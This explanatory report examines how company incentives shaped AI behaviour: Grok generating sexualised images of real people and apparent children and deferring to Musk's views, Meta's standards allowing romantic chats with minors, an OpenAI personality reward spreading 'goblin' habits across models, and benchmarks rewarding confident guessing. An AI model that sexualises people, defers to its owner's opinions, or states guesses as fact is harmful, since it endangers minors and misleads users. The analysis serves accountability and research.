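In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so that anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph. Users asked it to undress real people, mostly by putting them in revealing clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to depict children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, which goes further than the estimate.

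Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. He said Grok refused illegal requests, though "adversarial hacking" of prompts might occasionally get around its refusals. But the person who worked on the image generator had seen requests to undress people since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. That figure is one person's recollection, not a measured rate. If it is roughly right, users seldom needed to manipulate their prompts, and Grok was complying with these requests long before December.

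In December, more people became able to request image edits, and X was not ready to catch the illegal results. Its filters usually found child abuse imagery by matching it against a database of known illegal images, which would not include a newly edited picture. According to two of the Post's sources, X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The teams also had trouble working out whom to contact at xAI.

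For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens on similar teams at rivals. Its job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so its size is better evidence of the company's priorities than of why this safeguard was missing. A small group of senior leaders shared responsibility for product safety and model behaviour, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

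xAI's response suggests that much of the problem lay outside the model's weights. The company first restricted image generation to paying users, then announced that it would block images of real people in revealing clothing wherever such images were illegal. A rule that varies by country almost certainly works through a filter or a setting, since xAI is unlikely to train a separate model for each jurisdiction. The Post found that American users could still make the images in the Grok app. The images therefore spread because the model complied with requests for them and no filter blocked the results. It's unclear whether the model complied because of the new labelling rules or because xAI had failed to train it to refuse.

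Musk's push seems to have helped Grok commercially. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period in December, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower, and Grok reached the top ten free apps. The Post notes that the scandal also brought Grok to wider attention. Musk was promoting a new model at the time, and people could make the images on X without downloading the app, so the figure doesn't show that sexual content caused the growth. It also doesn't show that people spent longer using Grok.

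California, Britain and the European Commission opened investigations into the images. Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, was still publishing updates on its case in October.

### Grok and its owner's opinions

Another of Grok's habits in 2025 had more to do with Musk's ownership of xAI than with usage. In early July, users complained that its answers had moved to the political right. Fortune (2025) reported that Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, attributed the shift to a change xAI had just made to the system prompt. Ashley St. Clair, a writer, told the Post that Musk often showed her messages in which he asked engineers to make Grok "more 'based'", slang for unafraid to offend. She is in a custody dispute with him, so she is not a neutral witness.

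Grok 4, released the same week, often searched X for Musk's posts before answering users who asked its opinion on subjects such as abortion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Its prompt instructed it to look for sources representing all sides and didn't ask it to look up Musk's views. In one exchange quoted in The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, the chatbot wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence".

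Willison (2025), who reproduced the behaviour, thought there was a good chance it was unintended. xAI similarly said that when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked up what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction to the prompt to rely on independent analysis instead. It also wrote that "a fix to the underlying model" was in the works, so it evidently did not think the prompt was the whole problem.

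If this explanation is right, Grok could defer to Musk even if no one had rewarded it for that. The model could identify its maker, search his posts, and treat a question about its own views as a question about his. This deference looks more like a disposition than Ani's jealousy does, because Grok's instructions did not tell it to defer. But the deference depended on wording, and Grok's answers drew on a wider range of sources when users asked whom "one" should support rather than whom Grok supported. xAI had not published a system card for the model at the time, so outsiders could not check whether its training had encouraged deference.

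### Meta's rules for its chatbots

The fullest evidence of what Meta allowed is an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Reuters reported on it in August 2025, and Global News ran the article as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

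The standards allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, but prohibited some of the more sexual language about children under 13. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed these passages after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the passages were erroneous and contradicted company policies prohibiting sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently.

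The document set limits on what chatbots could do. It did not tell them to flirt, and it stated that the permitted replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". But limits can also affect training. A contractor who followed the standards would not have marked a romantic reply to a child as a violation, so the model would not have learned from that data to avoid such replies. If another part of training rewarded replies that users found engaging, as Meta's character team did, flirtation could then become more common without anyone asking for it. This is plausible, but no published evidence shows that it happened.

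Teenagers' own chats may also have contributed. US Senator Markey (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg that, in 2023, Meta had told his office it was imperative to "build models on data from teens, as well as adults". He also asked how Meta used the standards when developing its chatbots. Outsiders would need that information to trace the standards' effect.

Current and former employees who had helped design and train the chatbots told Reuters that the standards reflected Meta's emphasis on boosting engagement. Two of them said that in 2024 meetings Zuckerberg scolded product managers for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring (RNZ, 2025). Meta did not comment on this. In April, Fortune (2025) summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation which reported that Zuckerberg had also pushed for looser limits that exempted romantic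 role-play from a ban on explicit content. Meta called the Journal's tests of its chatbots "manufactured".

The standards also let the chatbot write an argument that one race is less intelligent than another, or a false story about a public figure if it carried a disclaimer. Engagement does not explain these rules well, since few users would come back every day for such content. The rules look more like the result of a general reluctance to restrict speech, which may also have influenced the rules on romance.

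### The documents filed in New Mexico

In January 2026, New Mexico's attorney general filed internal Meta emails and messages in a lawsuit against the company. *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), a Reuters report published by Aaj TV, shows that senior staff had objected to Meta's AI companions around the time of their release in early 2024. Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, wrote that it was neither advisable nor defensible to market a product that let adults create romantic characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become the main way teenagers used the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" that.

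The filing cites no documents written by Zuckerberg, so his views appear only in other people's accounts. In a February 2024 message, an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block sexually explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. According to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations. In March, one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. The same exchange mentioned work on romantic chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use.

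Meta accused the state of "cherry-picking". Stone also attacked Reuters' original headline, which said that Zuckerberg had blocked curbs on "sex-talking chatbots for minors". According to Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026), he pointed out that the article cited a document in which Zuckerberg favoured such a curb. Stone was right about explicit conversations with younger teenagers, and Zuckerberg seems to have sided with Sinha and Davis on underage romantic characters. But Stone did not address parental controls or romantic chatbots for teenagers, where the messages suggest that Zuckerberg or the leaders under him chose the looser option.

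The documents are also weaker evidence about engagement than the case's publicity might suggest. According to the meeting summary, Zuckerberg's reasons were "general principles of choice and non-censorship", and no usage target appears in the messages quoted in the report. An executive may describe a commercial decision in terms of principle, but the main evidence that Meta loosened the rules to raise engagement is what employees told Reuters in 2025.

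### How much of the New Mexico case concerned chatbots

Very little of the judgment against Meta was about chatbots. New Mexico sued in December 2023, before the companions came out. *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (New Mexico Department of Justice, 2026) mainly alleges that Meta made deceptive claims about safety, used algorithms that steered minors towards harm, lacked effective age checks and designed its platforms to be addictive. In March 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. In August, a judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, mostly for mental health treatment.

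The August ruling, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), has 201 numbered paragraphs, four of which deal with chatbots. One cites expert testimony that adults and adolescents could misuse chatbots for sexualised interactions. The others call such misuse foreseeable, order Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and bar adults from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with minors. None of the four mentions the Content Risk Standards, Zuckerberg's decisions or how Meta trained its models.

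Nearly everything else in the ruling concerns Facebook and Instagram. The court found that Meta had designed features to maximise engagement and that these harmed teenagers. It quoted an internal presentation from 2023 that described the ranking of posts for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms". A company can include its goal in the formula a recommendation algorithm uses to decide what each person sees, whereas a chatbot's developer has to pursue that goal less directly. The ruling therefore supports the view that Meta pursued teenagers' attention, but it doesn't establish that this shaped its chatbots.

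ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reported that Meta said it would appeal. According to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), the two sums total $942 million, about 1.6% of Meta's 2025 profit of roughly $60 billion, and investors seemed unconcerned. PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) covers a much larger penalty, for deceiving users about privacy on Facebook.

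### Comparing the two companies

Only xAI's case involves a specific usage number that staff connect to the company's top executive. The evidence for it comes from just two people, and the metric was time spent in conversation. That metric explains the companions' behavior well, since their prompts told them to keep people talking. It explains the image scandal less well, because someone who asks for an edited photograph may be finished in seconds. A general wish for growth is a better explanation for the images. At Meta, the character team's paper openly gives engagement as its goal, and employees say that Zuckerberg found the safer chatbots dull, but no public document connects his decisions to a usage number.

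The product changes are better documented. xAI's prompts and Meta's standards exist in writing, and Meta confirmed that its document was genuine. The evidence that xAI changed its labelling rules comes from former employees, though several gave consistent accounts. Specialists at both companies warned about the risks beforehand.

Much less is known about how these changes affected the models. The Wall Street Journal found in 2025 that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users of all ages, but testing finished chatbots can't show whether they would have done the same under stricter standards. Models learn to write romance from the fiction and online chat in their pretraining data, and will often do so on request unless later training discourages it. A company may therefore get a flirtatious chatbot by leaving out a restriction. Meta's character team sharply reduced refusals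 during its project, which fits Zuckerberg's reported complaint, but the team's paper does not report refusals of romantic requests separately.

The companies' remedies don't settle the matter either. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI companions until a new version was ready, and X began blocking some images in certain countries. These measures control who can use a model and for what, but they don't change the model's dispositions. They can take effect within days, and a company can lift them just as quickly.

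## How a reward for one ChatGPT personality spread to other models

From late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit mainly to a reward the company had created for one optional ChatGPT personality. The habit was far less serious than the cases involving Musk and Zuckerberg, but OpenAI has published a much fuller account of it. Little is publicly known about how Musk's and Zuckerberg's decisions affected their companies' training.

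### The Nerdy personality

ChatGPT lets users choose the style and tone of its replies, a feature OpenAI extended after many people found GPT-5 cold. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, one of the options until March 2026 was "Nerdy". Choosing it added a system prompt with instructions to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

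OpenAI also trained its models to follow such personality instructions. During reinforcement learning, it used a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style and applied it only to replies written with the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI did not intend the reward to encourage mentions of goblins. It presumably wanted a personality that people would enjoy, but no public evidence connects the reward to a usage target.

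### How OpenAI traced the habit

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. It reported only the increases, not how often the words appeared, so both may still have been rare.

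Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Some users complained that "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*. This time OpenAI found that Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. If OpenAI counted each response containing the word once, the rate for Nerdy responses divided by the rate for all others is

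(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

A Nerdy response was therefore about 78 times as likely as other responses to contain the word, assuming OpenAI counted each response once. If it counted every occurrence, part of the gap could come from responses that repeated the word.

The prompt alone might have explained this, since it asks for playful language about a strange world. To check the training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward tended to score the replies with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

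Replies with goblins in them were probably more playful in other ways too, so this comparison does not show that the word itself raised the score. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the same replies again, but its account does not mention such a test. The effect on the model would be much the same either way, because training makes everything in a high-scoring reply more likely, including incidental word choices.

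OpenAI then tracked creature mentions over the course of training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To illustrate with invented numbers, mentions might rise from 1% to 4% of replies with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.08% without it. Mentions would still be far more common with the prompt, but they would have quadrupled in both settings, even though the reward applied only with the prompt.

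This is OpenAI's best evidence that the reward changed behaviour outside the setting where the company applied it. Something else in training could also have made creature words more common everywhere. To rule that out, OpenAI would have to train the same model without the Nerdy reward, and it does not report doing so. It concludes only that the evidence "suggests" the habit transferred from Nerdy training.

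In ChatGPT, the increase was less even across personalities. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives figures from OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Goblin mentions rose by 3,881% with the Nerdy personality, 737% with Quirky and 265% with Friendly, but fell with Efficient and Professional. The habit may have spread through the model's weights but still depended on the prompt, with playful instructions bringing it out and businesslike ones suppressing it.

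The reward probably strengthened an existing tendency rather than creating one. Gizmodo reports that some users had been noticing ChatGPT's mentions of creatures for at least a year before OpenAI explained them, and OpenAI accepts that the pattern may have begun before GPT-5.1.

### The loop through model-written examples

OpenAI thinks a feedback loop helped the habit spread. The loop starts when training rewards a playful style and some of the high-scoring replies happen to mention goblins. The updated model then mentions goblins more often in its rollouts, the replies it writes during training. OpenAI reuses some rollouts as examples for fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on them learns to mention goblins too, even if the Nerdy reward is no longer in use, and its own rollouts can then supply examples for the next model.

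Reusing replies can also spread a habit beyond the setting where a model learned it. If a developer trains the next model on Nerdy replies without the Nerdy prompt, that model learns to answer everyone that way. OpenAI has not said whether it did this.

Training a new model on an older model's output does not usually make a habit more common. If 3% of a model's replies mention goblins, about 3% of a random sample will too, and there is no particular reason to expect a new model trained on that sample to mention them more often. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). They gave models traits such as sycophancy or a superstitious faith in luck, then trained each new model on text from the one before. The traits mostly faded or stayed the same, and in trials with free-form documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270.

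Traits grew reliably when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model to prefer its latest replies to those of the original model. The growth mostly disappeared when they restarted from the original model in each round. These experiments used fairly small models and traits that the researchers had deliberately planted. If OpenAI's models behave similarly, the reward was the main reason goblins became common, while training on model-written examples preserved the habit and spread it to other models.

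### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's goblin mentions dropped. Retiring a personality removes its system prompt but doesn't change the model's weights. A large drop was to be expected, since two-thirds of ChatGPT's goblin mentions had come from Nerdy. The other third came from conversations without the Nerdy prompt.

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins rose again. OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause, and later discovered many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in its fine-tuning data. The search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, from The Decoder, reports that when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in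 text characters, he got something that looked more like a goblin.

OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5, which already had the habit, it added an instruction to Codex's system prompt not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

### Why some habits spread and others do not

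OpenAI's case prompted a controlled experiment. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models to say "goblin" while one particular system prompt was in place, then tested them with other prompts. They measured how narrowly the habit had stayed with its original prompt as

Δ = rate with the training prompt − average rate with other prompts

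When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the Llama model used the word "goblin" in 60.1% of replies with that prompt and 50.5% with the other prompts. The gap (Δ) was only 9.6 points, so the habit had spread almost completely to the other prompts. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the gap was 61.9 points in one set of tests, so the habit spread much less.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when it has no other instructions. They suggest that training in a setting close to this persona changes behaviour everywhere, while training in a more distant one mainly changes the character the model plays in that setting. They measured each prompt's distance by comparing the model's internal activity under that prompt with its activity under no added prompt. They repeated the experiment with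 15 training prompts and four behaviours, including sycophancy. More distant prompts tended to produce narrower habits, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

By this theory, the word "goblin" should have spread less in OpenAI's models than it did, because the Nerdy prompt also described a playful mentor. Earlier training may explain why it spread further. When the researchers first taught a model to say "goblin" with no added system prompt and then taught it sycophancy under other prompts, Δ for sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. OpenAI trains its models in several stages, so earlier stages could have made a later reward for Nerdy spread further. Nobody has tested this on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's reward worked differently from the direct examples in this experiment.

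The researchers also found a way to contain a habit. They added a penalty to the ordinary training loss, the quantity that fine-tuning tries to reduce:

L = L_task + average over x of D_KL(f₀(· | s₀, x) ‖ f_θ(· | s₀, x))

Here x is a user's message, s₀ is the default prompt, f₀ is the original model and f_θ is the model in training. D_KL measures how far the new model's reply probabilities have moved from the original's. The penalty therefore discourages changes in the model's default behavior while allowing changes under the training prompt. In the Qwen model, the penalty cut goblin mentions with other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions with the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. A developer using this method would not need to know in advance which habit might spread.

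Developers also rely on transfer to spread good behaviour to new situations, so they do not want to prevent all of it. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved a model's results on several other tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but found much weaker effects in other models.

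### Outside evidence and criticism of the fix

OpenAI explained why its models mentioned goblins so often only after outsiders had found the Codex instruction in code it had published. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on 28 April, the day before OpenAI gave its account. Arena, a site where the public compares models, also posted a chart showing that GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" more over time in its traffic, where they had no instruction against those words. The chart supports OpenAI's claim that the words became more common, but only OpenAI has the training records needed to check the cause.

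One outsider's tests were misleading. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes asking several GPT models for a creature beginning with G. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" in all ten attempts. It also didn't mention goblins in ten replies to an open question about fantasy and adventure. The post concluded that the goblins probably didn't come from training on human feedback. But one-word answers leave no room for metaphors, and ten replies are too few to reveal an uncommon habit. A commenter who had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour saw goblins in every other reply of one conversation.

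PC Gamer called the Codex instruction a "band aid", and *the goblins are the paperclips*, a critical essay on LessWrong, described the fix as "asking the model nicely". Those phrases fairly describe what OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, since the instruction suppresses the habit in one product without removing it from the weights. But they leave out OpenAI's changes to the reward and the training data for later models.

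Filtering out creature words may not be enough, however, because earlier research found that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated text. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tests how long such a trait lasts. Researchers gave a model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered these to leave only digits and punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the result and repeated the process for ten generations. Earlier experiments suggest that this transmission depends on a form of fine-tuning that makes only limited changes to a model, so it may not affect OpenAI's main training.

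A broader weakness is that OpenAI removed one reward after finding one side effect. Its account does not say whether it checked the rewards for other personalities or looked for habits other than verbal tics.

### Habits that a word search would miss

*the goblins are the paperclips* argues that people noticed this habit only because it was a single noun that anyone could search for. A reward might also change how often a model uses a tool, how confident it sounds or how it interprets an ambiguous question, and people might not connect the change to the reward. The essay concludes that such cases are probably much more common than the known ones. That is plausible, but one traced case cannot show how common they are.

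Users complained about overfamiliarity in November 2025, but the investigation turned to specific words, and every figure OpenAI published is about creatures. The company has not said whether overfamiliarity increased, which reward might have favoured it, or whether it declined after the Nerdy personality was removed. Rewarding a model for playing a playful mentor could plausibly make it too familiar in other conversations, but the published evidence neither supports nor rules this out.

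OpenAI could investigate overfamiliarity by having a language model grade replies for it, then checking which rewards favoured the replies with high grades. OpenAI already grades models for sycophancy. But someone would first have to suspect the trait and decide where friendliness becomes excessive. Complaints and A/B tests might fail to reveal it, as with subtle flattery.

OpenAI has since tried to disclose problems earlier. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company published six other cases of misbehaviour, along with a framework for reporting such cases whether or not it has "fully explained or mitigated" them. Early reports would let outsiders investigate before OpenAI settles on an explanation. But OpenAI still has to notice a habit and take it seriously, which it took months to do with the goblins.

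## Leaderboard scores, confident guessing and pleasing style

OpenAI created the reward that spread goblins through its models, and nobody outside the company could see it. Outsiders design public tests and rankings and publish the results, but the scores can still affect how a model behaves if a developer uses them to decide how to train it or which version to release.

### Why developers care about rankings

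The best-known ranking by public vote is Chatbot Arena, which began at UC Berkeley in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. LMArena, the organisation that runs it, turns the votes into scores. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were using those scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

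According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a developer typically ends up with several candidate models, each better at different things, and a clear lead on a leaderboard like Chatbot Arena can tip the choice of which to release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which builds models itself, so they probably know this from experience. They also point out that in November 2024 a Google model took the top place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. No company develops a new model in a week, so Google had probably been testing several at once.

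This is good evidence that developers want high rankings. It says less about how much they change their models to get them.

### How a test can reward guessing

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations begin in pretraining and persist through later training partly because of how people score models. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech.

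Some of a model's errors arise in pretraining, whatever the company's incentives. A model easily learns patterns such as spelling, but no pattern links a person's name to their birthday. The researchers prove that, under simplified conditions, a pretrained model's error rate on facts like birthdays should be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

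Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but most tests give it no credit for doing so. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average if it answers and zero if it abstains, so answering is better whenever p is above zero.

In a hypothetical example, two models know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. The first says "I don't know" to the other 40. The second guesses on those 40 and gets 10 right. The second model scores 70 and the first 60, although the second also gave the user 30 wrong answers.

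Kalai and colleagues would subtract points for wrong answers. They choose a confidence threshold, t, and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the model's confidence, p, exceeds the threshold, t.

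With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. On the ordinary test, the expected score for answering at 60% confidence would be 0.6 points, so the model would have no reason to abstain.

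Penalising errors is an old idea, and some school examinations do it. The main addition in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it as a student would. The paper also calls for making this change to the well-known tests that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore.

### How the main tests treat "I don't know"

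Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests that were influential in 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users' messages on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest that an unhelpful "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors could get a 5 or 6.

The figure of nine out of ten probably overstates the problem for factual questions. The nine include SWE-bench, where the model repairs software, and IFEval, where it does tasks such as writing 300 words without a comma. "I don't know" is seldom a sensible reply to either. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, agrees that tests without penalties encourage models and developers to attempt every question, but notes that attempts that might fail are useful in coding.

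Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of scoring on newer models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the Nature version of their paper. They gave four models 4,326 short factual questions. They then added a simple check, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table shows the results scored with and without a one-point penalty for errors.

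| Model | Right answers per 100, without check → with check | Right minus wrong per 100, without check → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 |

For all four models, a developer that counted only right answers would reject the check, while one that also subtracted wrong answers would adopt it.

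In another part of the experiment, the researchers told the models how they would score the answers. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering nothing. They kept guessing too often even when told about the penalty, which suggests a disposition to guess and not just a response to how people usually word questions.

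### Objections to the guessing argument

The experiment shows which scoring rule favours a fix, but not that any developer rejected one because of a leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues write that developers effectively optimise test scores throughout a model's development, including when choosing data and algorithms. Their paper includes no internal records of such choices, and they did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it guessed less.

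One of their own examples also suggests that developers don't judge models by accuracy alone. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question in the same set and got more than three-quarters wrong. The later GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors, and OpenAI released it even though its accuracy was slightly lower.

This explanation is also convenient for a developer, because it places much of the responsibility on tests that the whole field uses. OpenAI can still choose to penalise wrong answers in its own training, however public leaderboards score them, although competition may discourage it from doing so.

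Human ratings could reward guessing too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a reward model may score a plausible made-up answer above one that admits ignorance. If so, changing the benchmarks would remove only some of the pressure to guess.

A more pessimistic objection is that hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a mathematical proof that every language model will hallucinate on some input. OpenAI's plain-language article, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they define hallucination differently. The proof counts any mismatch between a model's output and the correct one, which would seem to include "I don't know", while OpenAI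 counts only confident falsehoods.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a test that states a penalty for wrong answers is less like ordinary use. They add that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores useful answers in between, such as "I would guess 1912, but check".

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. It calculates what it calls the hallucination rate, as defined on the page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

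wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the remaining questions, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

The table's rates for the two OpenAI models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and most of the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The rate for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort comes from the AA-Omniscience page. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

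| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (October 2026) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (October 2026) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | High | 4% |

The figures can't support the conclusion that OpenAI and Anthropic reward guessing and Google doesn't, because the hallucination rate partly reflects which questions are left once a model has answered the ones it knows. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable gets about 12% of questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, nearly as high as Astra's, even though it is the most reliable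 model by net score. A tiny model with 1.7 billion weights surely knows far less than Fable, but its rate is only 8% because it seldom guesses.

Hallucination rates also change quickly within one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate on an older set of questions had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the first version of the test in late 2025 because of its high accuracy, but its hallucination rate was also high, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Less than a year later, Gemini 4 Argon had one of the lowest rates of any model. Neither company's need for customers can have changed that much in that time, so changes in training are a likelier cause. The developers have not said what they changed or why.

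A model's measured hallucination rate also depends on the test. OpenAI first reported a rate of 4.2% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% later the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance. Both figures are far below the 51% on AA-Omniscience, which uses deliberately hard questions and leaves correct answers out of the calculation.

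### Rankings that penalise guessing

Some of what Kalai and colleagues asked for has since happened. The net score on AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which is their formula with t = 0.5. Artificial Analysis also ranks models overall with its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. In the October 2026 version, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and "non-hallucination" for 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

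That 5% can matter more than it seems. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Half of its 40 failures are wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is 50%. If non-hallucination is 100% minus that rate, the model earns 10 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.50 = 8.5 points towards the index. If it guesses on the last 20 and gets 5 right, its accuracy rises to 65%, but all 35 of its failures are now wrong answers. Its hallucination rate is then 100%, and it earns 10 × 0.65 + 5 × 0 = 6.5 points. Guessing would raise its place in a ranking by accuracy, but it lowers its index score by two points.

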